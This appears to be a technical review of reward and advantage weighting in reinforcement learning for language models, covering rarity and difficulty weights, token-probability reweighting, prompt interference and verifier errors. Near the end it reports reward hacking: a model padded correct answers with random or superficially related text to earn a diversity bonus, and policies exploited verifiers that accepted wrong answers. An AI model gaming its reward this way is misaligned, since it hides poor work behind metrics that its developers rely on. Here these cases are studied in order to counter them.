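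That other grading directly tests weighting by the complexity of an action. The agent can call several tools in one step, and the team graded a step as easy if it required one tool, moderate if two and difficult if more. Accuracy was 86.1% on single steps and 78.0% on whole tasks, 0.6 and 1.6 points lower than with no weighting. The number of tools may be a poor measure of difficulty. Filling in three labelled fields is easy but takes three calls, while a single click may require finding the right link among hundreds.

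This is very weak evidence on whether to scale rewards by complexity. It comes from one 7-billion-parameter model in one domain, and the loss is about five steps and five tasks, which could be due to chance. It also tests only one definition of complexity, and a designer could instead count the arguments in a tool call or the earlier results that the call depends on.

### Rare subjects

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, apply frequency weights to whole domains. They trained small models on 4,000 questions from four domains: mathematics, factual questions, science questions and the classification of film reviews. One domain supplied 75% of the questions and the other three about 8.3% each. They multiplied rewards by log(1 + 1/f), by the square of that logarithm or by 1/f, where f is the domain's share of the data. They computed advantages by subtracting the group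 mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, which would have cancelled the weight.

A question from a rare domain then counts 3.0, 9.2 or 9.0 times as much as one from the common domain. The squared logarithm and the inverse are therefore almost the same weighting apart from their overall scale, although the paper presents the inverse as the most aggressive of the three. The two still gave very different results on LLaMA3.2-1B. The squared logarithm averaged 27.5% and the inverse 22.6% when most training questions were mathematics, but 25.5% and 30.1% when most were film reviews. Results for that model probably vary by several points between runs.

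The plain logarithm had the best average. DISCO, the full method, combines the logarithm with a difficulty weight of 1/p, where p is the group's solve rate. Once the mean is subtracted, this weight gives exactly MaxRL's advantage. The table shows average accuracy across five benchmarks and the four skewed training sets.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | LLaMA3.2-1B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
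| GRPO | 46.17 | 64.97 | 26.29 |
| Dr. GRPO | 47.14 | 64.85 | 25.97 |
| Domain weight only | 45.91 | 64.99 | 26.98 |
| Difficulty weight only | 46.05 | 64.73 | 27.88 |
| Both (DISCO) | 47.80 | 64.91 | 27.94 |

Dr. GRPO is the closest baseline for the domain weight, because neither run divides by the standard deviation. Relative to Dr. GRPO, the domain weight changed accuracy by −1.2, +0.1 and +1.0 points on the three models. Adding it to the difficulty weight raised the smallest model's accuracy by 1.75 points and barely changed that of the other two.

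On the smallest model, the imbalance lowered GRPO's average only slightly. GRPO averaged 46.7% with equal numbers of questions from each domain and 45.8% to 46.4% on the skewed sets. DISCO scored 47.8% on the skewed sets, higher than GRPO on balanced data, so its gain can't come only from correcting the imbalance.

DISCO's largest gain was on Qwen3-0.6B, from 36.5% to 40.9%. When factual questions dominated training, accuracy on film reviews rose from 57.9% under GRPO to 82.6% under DISCO. Accuracy on the common subject sometimes fell. In the run trained mostly on mathematics, accuracy on a mathematics test dropped from 43.4% to 41.7%. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues did not test the two weights separately on this model.

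### Vulnerable code

A model can also neglect one kind of answer even when the data are balanced. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VULPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find security flaws in C and C++ code. Their data pair each vulnerable function with its patched version, so half the examples are vulnerable. But calling code safe is easier than identifying a specific flaw. In a preliminary experiment that rewarded the model for naming the correct category of flaw, the model learned to call everything safe.

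To counter this, VULPO multiplies the advantages on vulnerable examples by a weight w greater than 1. The weight depends on the true label and applies to both right and wrong answers, so missing a flaw is penalised more, and the model can't get the higher weight just by reporting a flaw. A second weight is larger for examples that the model seldom gets right.

A simplified case shows how large w needs to be. Suppose a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and the model can't distinguish vulnerable code from patched code. If it reports a flaw in vulnerable code, it names the right one with probability s. For each pair of functions, always answering "safe" earns 1 − w in total, while always reporting a flaw earns w(2s − 1) − 1. The two strategies earn the same when w = 1/s. If the model names the right flaw 40% of the time, always reporting a flaw earns more than always answering "safe"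 only when w is above 2.5. The right weight should therefore fall as the model gets better at naming flaws.

After training, the model judged both versions of a function correctly in 22.6% of attempts, about three times the rate of the untrained Qwen3-4B. Li, Yu and colleagues credit the label weight with reducing the bias toward "safe". But the threefold gain also reflects training on a larger model's worked analyses and a reward for sound reasoning, so it does not measure the weight's contribution alone.

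### Steps that many rollouts share

How often tokens appear within a single group also matters. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) examines rollouts that begin with exactly the same tokens. GRPO gives each rollout its own advantage, but the shared tokens receive the sum of those advantages, which equals the average advantage multiplied by the number of rollouts that contain them.

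Suppose five of eight rollouts open with the same step and only one of the five succeeds, while two of the other three succeed. Each success has an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. The advantages for the shared step add up to −1.81, so training makes it less likely, even though one of the successful rollouts began that way. Dividing by the number of rollouts that share the step would change the total to −0.36, which would still discourage the step, but less strongly.

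Sullivan and Koller consider the dependence on the number of rollouts a flaw, because it can make the policy less likely either to explore alternatives or to repeat successful rollouts. To correct for it, their variant, λ-GRPO, adds a normalising factor to the loss. They report that λ-GRPO beat GRPO on reasoning benchmarks and reached its peak performance about twice as fast.

The larger push on a common step makes sense if the goal is to maximise the average reward, because changing that step affects more of the policy's outputs. Dividing by the count is a form of inverse-frequency weighting, and like the other weights, it changes what the algorithm maximises. The gains on reasoning problems may also not carry over to a phone agent, whose rollouts for one screen may consist mostly of the same tap.

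## Should rare tokens count for more or for less?

Researchers disagree about whether improbable tokens should get more or less weight. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (May 2025), Yang, Luo and colleagues argued that these tokens already influence updates too much and should get less weight. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (March 2026), Huang, Meng and colleagues gave them more weight and reported better results than with the opposite weighting. The two weightings differ less than this disagreement suggests, and later tests don't consistently favour either.

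A rare token can appear in a routine answer to an easy problem, as when a policy that nearly always writes "therefore" writes "whence" instead. An unusual solution, such as summing the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing them off, may contain only one improbable token, at the point where the pairing starts. Weighting tokens by rarity gives "whence" and that token the same weight if they are equally improbable.

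### Why an improbable token has a larger gradient

The scores that a softmax turns into probabilities are called logits. If the policy samples token k, the derivative of log π(k) is

1 − π(k) for the logit of token k, and −π(j) for the logit of any other token j

The other tokens' probabilities sum to 1 − π(k), so the absolute values of these derivatives sum to 2(1 − π(k)). With an advantage of 1, the total gradient magnitude across the logits is 0.2 for a token of probability 0.9 and 1.8, nine times as large, for a token of probability 0.1.

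Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient at every earlier layer lies between two multiples of 1 − π(k), but these bounds can be far apart. If the most that each layer can stretch a gradient is 10% more than the least, the bounds differ by a factor of at least 14 after 28 layers. Their measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model are more convincing, with gradients roughly proportional to 1 − π(k).

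*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues the opposite, that improbable tokens get weak updates because the policy seldom samples them. Both descriptions are accurate. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. On average, ten samples produce nine updates of size 0.2 from the common token and one of size 1.8 from the rare token, so each token contributes a total of 1.8. If every sample has the same advantage, these updates cancel and the policy doesn't change.

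A weight based on token probability upsets this balance. Late in a solution that is on the right track, both tokens may have a positive advantage. Giving the rare token less weight then moves the policy toward the common one, while giving it more weight moves the policy toward the rare one. These effects reverse when both advantages are negative.

### Giving rare tokens less weight

Yang and colleagues looked for interference between tokens while training a model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who always lies and who always tells the truth. Updating only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of common tokens, those above 0.75, more than updating on the common tokens themselves did. Slightly fewer than half of the common tokens with a positive advantage became more probable after a full update. Some of this may be harmless, since common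 words appear in both correct and wrong answers. The test used plain gradient descent, whereas the training used AdamW.

Their simpler remedy, advantage reweighting, changes each token's advantage to

[απ + (1 − α)] × A

where π is the token's probability. The other, Low-Probability Token Isolation or Lopti, updates the model on tokens with probabilities of at most 0.5 and then separately on the rest. If the first update wrongly lowers the probability of a common token in a correct answer, that token's gradient grows, so the second update corrects it more strongly. Reversing the order did worse than plain GRPO, and training eventually collapsed. Lopti made each training step 40% to 45% longer.

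Relative to GRPO, reweighting raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the puzzles by 36%, Lopti raised it by 38%, and the two together raised it by 46%. With REINFORCE++, a related algorithm, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 56% to 67% with reweighting, 72% with Lopti and 79% with both. On the hardest puzzles, which involve seven people, using both raised its accuracy from 43% to 69%. A model can therefore improve substantially on hard problems even when rare tokens get less weight.

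The gains in mathematics were much smaller. Reweighting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score by 1.0 points with one training set and 1.3 with another, and Lopti raised it by 0.6 and 0.8. Combining the two methods brought no further gain. Yang and colleagues used one random seed for all their experiments. On the puzzles, reweighting with α outside 0.2 to 0.3 could do worse than GRPO.

### Giving rare tokens more weight

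Huang and colleagues studied released models to find which tokens reinforcement learning had changed. They let the original model write solutions, but whenever it chose a token that training had made much less likely, they replaced it with one sampled from the trained model. Replacing about 10% of tokens was enough to match the trained model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME. The tokens whose probability had risen most were unlikely both before and after training.

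They also trained a model while excluding the least probable tokens from sampling. Accuracy fell substantially even when the excluded tokens held only about 5% of the probability at each position. This is evidence against removing rare tokens, but Yang and colleagues only reduce their weight. With α = 0.1, their value for mathematics, every token keeps at least 90% of its weight.

The new weighting changes the advantage to

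[1 + α(1 − π)] × A

This is Yang and colleagues' formula with the sign of α reversed. The table gives both formulas in the earlier form and shows that neither changes the ninefold difference in gradients much.

| Setting | α in Yang and colleagues' formula | Weight at π = 0.9 | Weight at π = 0.1 | Rare token's gradient relative to the common one's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, puzzles | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 6.8 |
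| Yang and colleagues, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 8.3 |
| No weight | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.1 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 9.7 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −0.2 | 1.02 | 1.18 | 10.4 |

The extra weight raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems from 44.3% under DAPO to 46.8%, and its pass@16 from 69.2% to 72.5%. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Huang and colleagues also tested the opposite weighting. Each cell gives average accuracy and pass@16.

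| Test | DAPO (%) | Less weight on rare tokens (%) | More weight on rare tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 35.73 / 54.09 | 36.35 / 55.27 | 39.06 / 60.58 |
| AIME 2025 | 17.60 / 30.45 | 13.02 / 20.69 | 18.54 / 36.72 |
| AMC | 73.04 / 89.03 | 79.97 / 84.93 | 73.64 / 89.69 |
| Average | 42.12 / 57.86 | 43.11 / 53.63 | 43.75 / 62.33 |

Both weightings had higher average accuracy than DAPO, and their averages differed by only 0.6 points. The ranking also varied by test. Giving rare tokens less weight was best by six points on the AMC, another American competition, but worst on the 2025 AIME.

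The gap in pass@16 is much larger, at 8.7 points, but the runs also differed in clipping. Huang and colleagues let a token's probability rise by 28% before clipping in the run with their own weighting, and by 24% in the run with Yang and colleagues' weighting. Yang and colleagues recommend the lower limit, and training with their weighting was unstable at 28%. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower entropy in the 24% run to the tighter limit, and its lower pass@16 to the lower entropy. They repeated training four times with their own weighting and got consistent results, but report no repeats with Yang and colleagues' weighting.

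In their own experiments, Yang and colleagues measured pass@16 only on the 2024 AIME, where both remedies raised it. Neither team tested the hundreds of attempts per problem at which sharpening usually becomes apparent.

### Clipping and repeated updates

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), which shares an author with Yang and colleagues' paper, addresses the conflict between their view and a proposal to train only on the 20% of tokens where the policy's entropy is highest. Sampling at these positions often produces improbable tokens. The paper suggests that the conflict may come from how many updates the algorithm makes from one batch of rollouts. Yang and colleagues made two updates per batch, while the team behind the high-entropy proposal made 16, as Huang and colleagues did.

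After a small update, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old probability, π, changes roughly in proportion to 1 − π. If the ratio typically changes by 2% for tokens with a probability of 0.9, it changes by 18% for tokens with a probability of 0.1, close to the usual clipping limit of 20%. Rare tokens dominate the gradient when there are few updates, because most of them stay within the limit. As the number of updates grows, clipping removes a large share of rare tokens from the gradient, and common tokens dominate instead. Reducing the weight of rare tokens then further weakens a signal that clipping has already reduced.

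The paper tested this by comparing both approaches with DAPO. The table shows the difference from DAPO's score in percentage points. HiTab is a set of questions about tables.

| Task and model size | Less weight on rare tokens, 2 updates | Same, 16 updates | High-entropy tokens only, 2 updates | Same, 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3B | −7.5 | −17.0 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| HiTab, 3B | +1.2 | −0.7 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
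| HiTab, 7B | +0.5 | +0.8 | −4.1 | −3.9 |
| Mathematics, 7B | −5.3 | −9.5 | −3.3 | −1.0 |

As the explanation predicts, more updates worsened results on three of the four rows when rare tokens were given less weight, and improved them on three of the four when training used only high-entropy tokens. But giving rare tokens less weight did badly on two tasks even with two updates, where it should have helped, and training only on high-entropy tokens never beat DAPO with 16 updates. The runs with 16 updates also used 16 prompts per update instead of 64, which makes each update noisier.

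The number of updates therefore can't be the whole explanation. The mathematics row uses the same model and training set on which Yang and colleagues found a gain. Training length may matter, since they went through that set once and the later paper went through it 15 times. The baselines also differ, because DAPO clips less tightly than Yang and colleagues' GRPO variant.

Two other teams found much smaller effects. *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used Yang and colleagues' released code with eight updates per batch, and accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.3 points on three sizes of Qwen2.5. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained each model three times and reports average gains of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.2 points from advantage reweighting. The 1.1-point gain, on Qwen3-4B-Base, is well outside the variation between runs. On the smallest model, almost all of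 the gain came from two science tests, and the average on six mathematics tests rose by only 0.1 points.

### The sign of the advantage

Both weightings treat rare tokens in correct and wrong answers alike, although updating on them has opposite effects. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) derives these effects for a small step in the logits. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and one of the rare ones appears in a correct answer. For every 0.122 the common token loses, the rewarded token gains 0.086 and the other rare token gains 0.036, despite earning no reward. Rewarding a rare token can therefore spread probability over unrelated alternatives.

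They counted a token as rare if its probability was below the sum of the squared probabilities at that position. That sum is 0.815 in the example. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using one group of tokens at a time.

| Tokens used | Advantage | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Positive | Falls | Stable, but reward soon levels off |
| Common | Negative | Rises | Collapse into random text |
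| Rare | Positive | Rises | Collapse into random text |
| Rare | Negative | Falls | Early gains, then collapse into repetitive text |

Giving more weight to all rare tokens strengthens one effect that raises entropy and another that lowers it. The net result depends on the mix of successes and failures, which varies with the model and data. *STARE* (2026) uses a similar four-way split to choose which tokens to reweight in order to keep entropy near a target.

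### Rare compared with what the policy expected

A probability of 0.1 can mean different things. If ten tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.1 and none is surprising. If another token has a probability of 0.9, the policy was confident and the sample went against its prediction. Lv and colleagues distinguish the two cases with an index

1 + log π / H

where H is the entropy at that position. The index is 0 in the ten-way tie and −6.1 when the alternative has a probability of 0.9. Their method trains only on tokens between −6 and an upper limit of 0.8 to 0.95, so it keeps the token in the tie and drops the surprising one. It also drops highly predictable tokens.

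On Qwen2.5-3B, this raised average accuracy from 18.5% to 21.8%. Dropping only the surprising tokens gave 19.1%, and dropping only the predictable ones gave 18.4%. Keeping tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, regardless of entropy, lowered accuracy to 16.2%. The method is sensitive to its upper limit: the best value differed for each of three model sizes, and the other values gave gains of 0.1 to 1.1 points.

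Lou and colleagues reduce the weight of surprising tokens only in correct answers, where such tokens may be mistakes that didn't prevent the right result. For example, one correct geometry solution contained stray Korean text and the word "Daisy". Their method, TACO, reduces a token's weight if its probability is below 0.01 × e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution, but keeps at least a tenth of the token's credit. The threshold is about 0.7% when the policy splits its probability 90 to 10 between two tokens. TACO improved accuracy over GRPO by 2.2 to 3.2 points on four models. On the smallest, a version that used probability without entropy gained about a third as much, and reducing the weight of randomly chosen tokens lowered accuracy. Raising the threshold tenfold affected many more tokens and hurt performance early in training.

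TACO leaves most moderately rare tokens alone, so it is largely compatible with giving them extra weight. It still conflicts with Huang and colleagues' formula on the most improbable tokens in correct answers, which the formula weights most heavily and TACO gives up to 90% less credit. Lou and colleagues did not include that formula among their baselines.

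## When does the weighting distort training?

All of these weights give some successes a larger share of the update, on the assumption that those successes are worth more. That assumption can fail because improving on a hard prompt may make the policy worse at others, a rare success may be luck, and an answer that passes the verifier may still be wrong. With only eight rollouts, a prompt may also look harder than it is.

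### Prompts that pull against each other

A prompt-level weight scales each prompt's update without changing its direction. For example, training for pass@k multiplies each prompt's pass@1 gradient by a non-negative number, so pass@k and pass@1 cannot conflict on a single prompt. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can still conflict when the update sums over many prompts.

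A prompt's agreement score is the inner product of its gradient with the average gradient over all prompts. A small step along the prompt's gradient improves performance on that prompt. It also raises average pass@1 if the score is positive, but lowers it if the score is negative. The average score equals the squared length of the average gradient, so it is never negative, although individual scores can be.

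The effect of a small weighted step on pass@1 is proportional to

average of (weight × agreement) = average weight × average agreement + covariance of weight and agreement

The covariance is negative when the larger weights go to prompts with lower agreement. If it is larger in magnitude than the other term, the step lowers pass@1. Barakat and colleagues derive this for pass@k, but the algebra holds for any prompt-level weight.

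Suppose four easy prompts each have an agreement of 0.4 and one hard prompt has an agreement of −0.8. The average is 0.16, so an unweighted step raises pass@1. If the hard prompt counts three times as much as each easy one, the weighted average is (4 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.8)/5 = −0.16, and the step lowers pass@1. The weighted average is zero when the hard prompt counts twice as much. MaxRL gives a prompt with a solve rate of 0.1 nine times the weight of one with a solve rate of 0.9, and F-GRPO with γ = 0.5 gives it three times the weight.

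Positive weights can produce a conflict only if at least one prompt has a negative agreement score and the weights favour such prompts strongly enough.

Barakat and colleagues measured the scores for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems that each model solved either rarely or nearly always. Hard problems tended to have negative scores and easy ones positive scores. The average score was positive with equal weights and negative with pass@k weights. This shows that interference exists, but it is weak evidence about mild weights, because the pass@k weights on hard and easy problems differed by a factor of more than 10²⁸ and the test left out problems of medium difficulty.

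Their training experiment is more informative. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to maximise pass@8 in five separate runs, each with 2,000 problems, and tested it on 500 others. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is negative when the objectives conflict.

| Training step | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.07 | 83.80 | +0.03 |
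| 125 | 69.79 | 84.48 | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.19 | 85.01 | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.46 | 85.03 | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.67 | 85.45 | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a margin of error of about half a point. The experiment had no matching run trained for pass@1, so it doesn't show how much of the fall the weighting caused. The weighting was also extreme for such a capable model. A problem it solved 70% of the time had a weight of about 0.002, while one it almost never solved had a weight near 8.

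Barakat and colleagues suggest clipping the weights, combining pass@k with pass@1, or checking the agreement of hard prompts before raising k, but they did not test these remedies. Their account fits the F-GRPO results, where steeper weights lowered pass@1, although nobody measured agreement in those runs.

### Lucky successes

An agent may reach the same state in several rollouts and act differently each time. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for agents, compares what happened after each action and adds a step-level advantage to the usual one. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can over-reward a rare action.

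In their example, eight rollouts of a household task reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. One takes action B and also succeeds. If a success earns 1, each success gets a step-level advantage of +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. The seven advantages for A average −0.05, while B gets +0.38. The update therefore favours B after a single try, even if B is usually the worse action. The share of states with such uneven evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training, as the policy increasingly repeated its preferred actions.

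By itself, this luck is mostly noise. Suppose B really works 40% of the time and the results for A stay the same. B's advantage is 0.38 when it succeeds and −1.73 when it fails, so its average advantage is 0.4 × 0.38 − 0.6 × 1.73 = −0.89, and GiGPO makes B less likely in the long run. A rarity weight that applies only to successes can turn the noise into a bias. If B's successes count seven times as much because A is seven times as common, B's average advantage becomes +0.02. Applying the weight to B's failures as well keeps the average negative but makes each update noisier.

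Li and colleagues correct the step-level advantage in two ways. They first pull each action's average return toward the average for the state:

adjusted return = (n × action's average + κ × state's average) / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of times the action was tried, and κ, set to 2, controls the strength of the pull. The method then multiplies the resulting advantage by a reliability weight, which is roughly the share of the variation in returns that the choice of action explains.

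In the example, the adjustment lowers B's estimated return from 1 to 0.92. The method then divides by the standard deviation of the adjusted returns, which largely restores the gap and gives B an advantage of +1.34. The reliability weight then reduces B's step-level credit to about 0.03, because the choice between A and B explains only 2% of the variation.

On the household tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 87.5% of the time with GiGPO alone, 89.8% with the adjustment, 89.6% with the reliability weight and 92.7% with both. On a simulated shopping site, using both raised success from 64.6% to 71.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained only 1.1 and 2.3 points, respectively. These results support the method but don't show that the rare actions it discouraged were worse.

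#### Correct answers that barely hold up

A whole answer can also be correct by luck. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, cut off each rollout after 90% of its reasoning and had the model finish it again several times. When the original was a short, correct answer to a hard problem, the new endings were correct only about 74% of the time on average. They were correct more often when the original correct answer was longer.

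Their conclusion that training on short successes reinforces low-quality reasoning may be too strong. If a model normally solves a problem one time in ten, reasoning that leads to the right answer 74% of the time is still much better than usual. But a reward of 1 overstates the quality of that reasoning, and a difficulty weight magnifies the error.

Their remedy replaces each rollout's reward with the average reward of its new endings. Suppose that in a group of eight, the only correct rollout scores 0.75, a wrong one scores 0.5 and the rest score 0. Their GRPO advantages are +2.14, +1.24 and −0.56, whereas the original rewards would give the correct one +2.65 and all the others −0.38. Since the wrong rollout now has a positive advantage, the method trains on one of its correct new endings instead of its original wrong one.

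Generating eight endings per rollout roughly doubles the compute needed for sampling. With this method, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model reached 95.4% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 91.5% with GRPO and 91.9% with GRPO using eight times as many rollouts. Qian and colleagues chose the best checkpoints using the test scores, and the gains on their other model were smaller. They did not combine the method with a difficulty weight.

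Limiting how much any token can contribute is a safeguard that takes less compute. In *Towards Better Training Signal*, Huang, Liu and Chen (2026) multiplied each token's advantage by its probability ratio. Prompts with solve rates below 30% produced a long tail of large positive values, and those with rates above 70% produced a long tail of large negative ones. Limiting this product to a fixed range improved the best accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points over GRPO. Setting the limit requires care because a token outside the range contributes nothing. For example, a limit below 2.65 would initially discard the only success in a group of eight.

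### Wrong answers that pass the verifier

Verifier errors matter most on hard prompts, where correct answers are scarce. Let p be the true solve rate, f the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and t the chance that it accepts a correct one. A share f(1 − p) of all rollouts is wrong but accepted, and a share t·p is correct and accepted. The share of rewarded answers that are wrong is therefore

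f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + t·p)

The table assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer (t = 1).

| True solve rate | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of rewarded answers, f = 1% | 91% | 50% | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Wrong share of rewarded answers, f = 5% | 98% | 83% | 31% | 5% | 0.6% |

The share is higher still if the verifier also misses correct answers to hard problems. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that language models acting as verifiers recognised fewer correct answers as problems became harder, but did not get consistently better or worse at catching wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a verifier that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. At that 49% rejection rate (t = 0.51), the 50% in the table becomes 66%.

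A prompt-level weight can shift the update toward prompts where the wrong share is high, though it doesn't change that share within a prompt. Suppose half the prompts in a batch have a solve rate of 1% and the other half have a solve rate of 50%, with f = 1% and t = 1. The next table shows how much of the total push toward rewarded answers goes to wrong ones.

| Algorithm | Very large groups | Groups of eight |
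|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| GRPO | 12% | 6% |
| MaxRL | 33% | 11% |

A response-level weight can also increase the share of credit that goes to wrong answers within a prompt. Suppose five of eight rollouts are correct and use the same method, two are wrong and the grader rejects them, and one is wrong in an unusual way but the grader accepts it. Dividing each advantage by the number of rollouts that share its method gives the accepted wrong answer as much credit as the five correct ones combined.

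#### Random and repeated errors

If the verifier's errors are random, these shares overstate the problem. At a solve rate of 1% with f = 1%, a correct answer earns 0.98 more than the group average. Wrong answers earn 0.01 less on average, because the verifier rejects nearly all of them. The updates are noisy but still favor correct answers on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of training, in which the policy learns if the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, drifts if the rates are equal, and collapses if wrong answers pass more often.

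Repeated verifier errors are more dangerous than random ones. If the verifier accepts the same wrong answer every time, that answer earns as much reward as a correct one, and training can make it common. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested such errors on arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, accepting any answer containing the word "python" reduced pass@1 from 85.6% to 0.6%, while random errors mostly just delayed learning.

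Verifier errors also tend to cluster by prompt. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), eight rollouts for one prompt carried only as much information about these errors as 1.7 independent rollouts. A false-positive rate of 1% may therefore mean that the verifier is reliable on most prompts and very unreliable on a few, in which case sampling more rollouts per prompt would not average the errors away.

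Errors in real test suites can be less harmful than the "python" example suggests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 programming tasks with either the original tests (about three per task) or generated tests (about a hundred per task). In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass under the original tests, every passing program failed the generated tests. In an audit of the main model, about half of these false positives were real bugs, and the rest had other causes, such as faulty generated tests. The original tests raised that model's training reward by 8.37 points, but its success on held-out tasks was only 0.20 points lower than with the generated tests. The false positives did not become more common over 400 training steps.

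#### Wrong reference answers

When a problem's answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects correct solutions, so the problem looks hard and gets a large difficulty weight. Suppose 4% of the problems in a dataset are hard and another 2% only look hard because their answer keys are wrong. A third of the apparently hard problems are then mislabelled, and the policy earns reward on those only for wrong answers.

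*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer key can mislead the policy only if the policy sometimes produces the same wrong answer. Otherwise the problem is merely wasted. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew, with a measurable drop at 20% to 30%. Changes to the training algorithm did not prevent the drop.

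None of these experiments varied a difficulty or rarity weight. The claim that weighting amplifies verifier errors is an inference from the arithmetic, and nobody has measured how large the effect is in practice.

The most direct remedy is to check the data before weighting it. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. The results predicted fairly well which tasks would reward wrong programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). A stronger verifier could also recheck only the successes on hard prompts, which would add little work because such successes are rare.

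### Gaming a bonus for variety

A policy can sometimes earn a rarity or diversity bonus without finding a new solution. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that learned to answer school-level word problems correctly and then add random text, which made its responses look more varied. When the bonus was then multiplied by the response's similarity to the question, the model began adding superficially related text instead.

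*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) warns that variety is easier to achieve than correctness, especially on hard problems. Its method caps the bonus for variety and gives it only to correct answers. *ExTra* (2026) also restricts its bonus to correct answers, and adds it after GRPO's normalisation so that the bonus doesn't distort the reward for correctness. These rules stop a policy from trading correctness for variety, but they would not stop the padding, since the padded answers were correct.

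Padding could also inflate weights based on the probability of the exact text, such as those in the unlikeliness reward and UCPO, because extra text makes a response less probable. This too is an inference. Verifiers that judge the whole response would help, and the padding did not appear when a learned reward model judged the whole response.

Whether the weighting distorts training also depends on which model is used to measure rarity. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) argues that measuring rarity under the current policy weakens the signal as the policy changes, and uses a frozen model instead. This keeps the measure stable, but an answer that is rare under the frozen model continues to be rewarded as rare even after the policy has made it common.

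### Difficulty estimated from a few rollouts

Even with a perfect verifier, a small group of rollouts gives a poor estimate of difficulty. If a prompt has a solve rate of 20%, all eight rollouts in a group fail 17% of the time. Among groups of eight with at least one success, exactly one rollout succeeds 97% of the time for a prompt with a 1% solve rate and 67% of the time for a prompt with a 10% solve rate. A weight computed from such a group therefore usually treats these two prompts alike, although the model solves one ten times as often as the other.

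Some researchers went further with such estimates, calling some hard prompts "unlearnable" because models occasionally earned a reward on them but hardly improved during training. When Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with a small model in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, the model did improve on these prompts, at about a third of the rate for "learnable" ones.

The set of unlearnable prompts also varied between training runs. Of the 292 prompts that the model solved in at most 10% of attempts, 218 earned no reward during training in at least one of five runs, and 64 earned no reward in any of the five. Excluding the 218 as unlearnable left 74 prompts, while excluding only the 64 left 228. In a later test with 128 attempts per prompt, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once.

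Most of the disagreement came from sampling. Chakma and colleagues measured agreement as the number of prompts that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. When they sorted prompts by the 10% threshold, using 32 attempts per prompt, agreement was 0.80 between two evaluations of the same model and 0.75 between evaluations of separately trained models. They estimate that agreement would be 0.63 with 8 attempts per prompt and 0.73 with 16, and that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts.

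Pooling attempts before applying the threshold increases agreement. With 128 attempts, agreement was 0.88 when all were pooled and 0.79 when four separate batches of 32 had to give the same label. A training algorithm could pool results from recent steps, although older results become less accurate as the policy changes.

Unreliable labels don't necessarily harm training. Chakma and colleagues removed two versions of the set from the training data, one containing about 5% of the usable training signal and the other 28%. The resulting models differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy, though the experiment could not reliably detect differences that small. Noisy estimates are therefore a bigger problem for claims about individual prompts than for a mild weight averaged over thousands of prompts.

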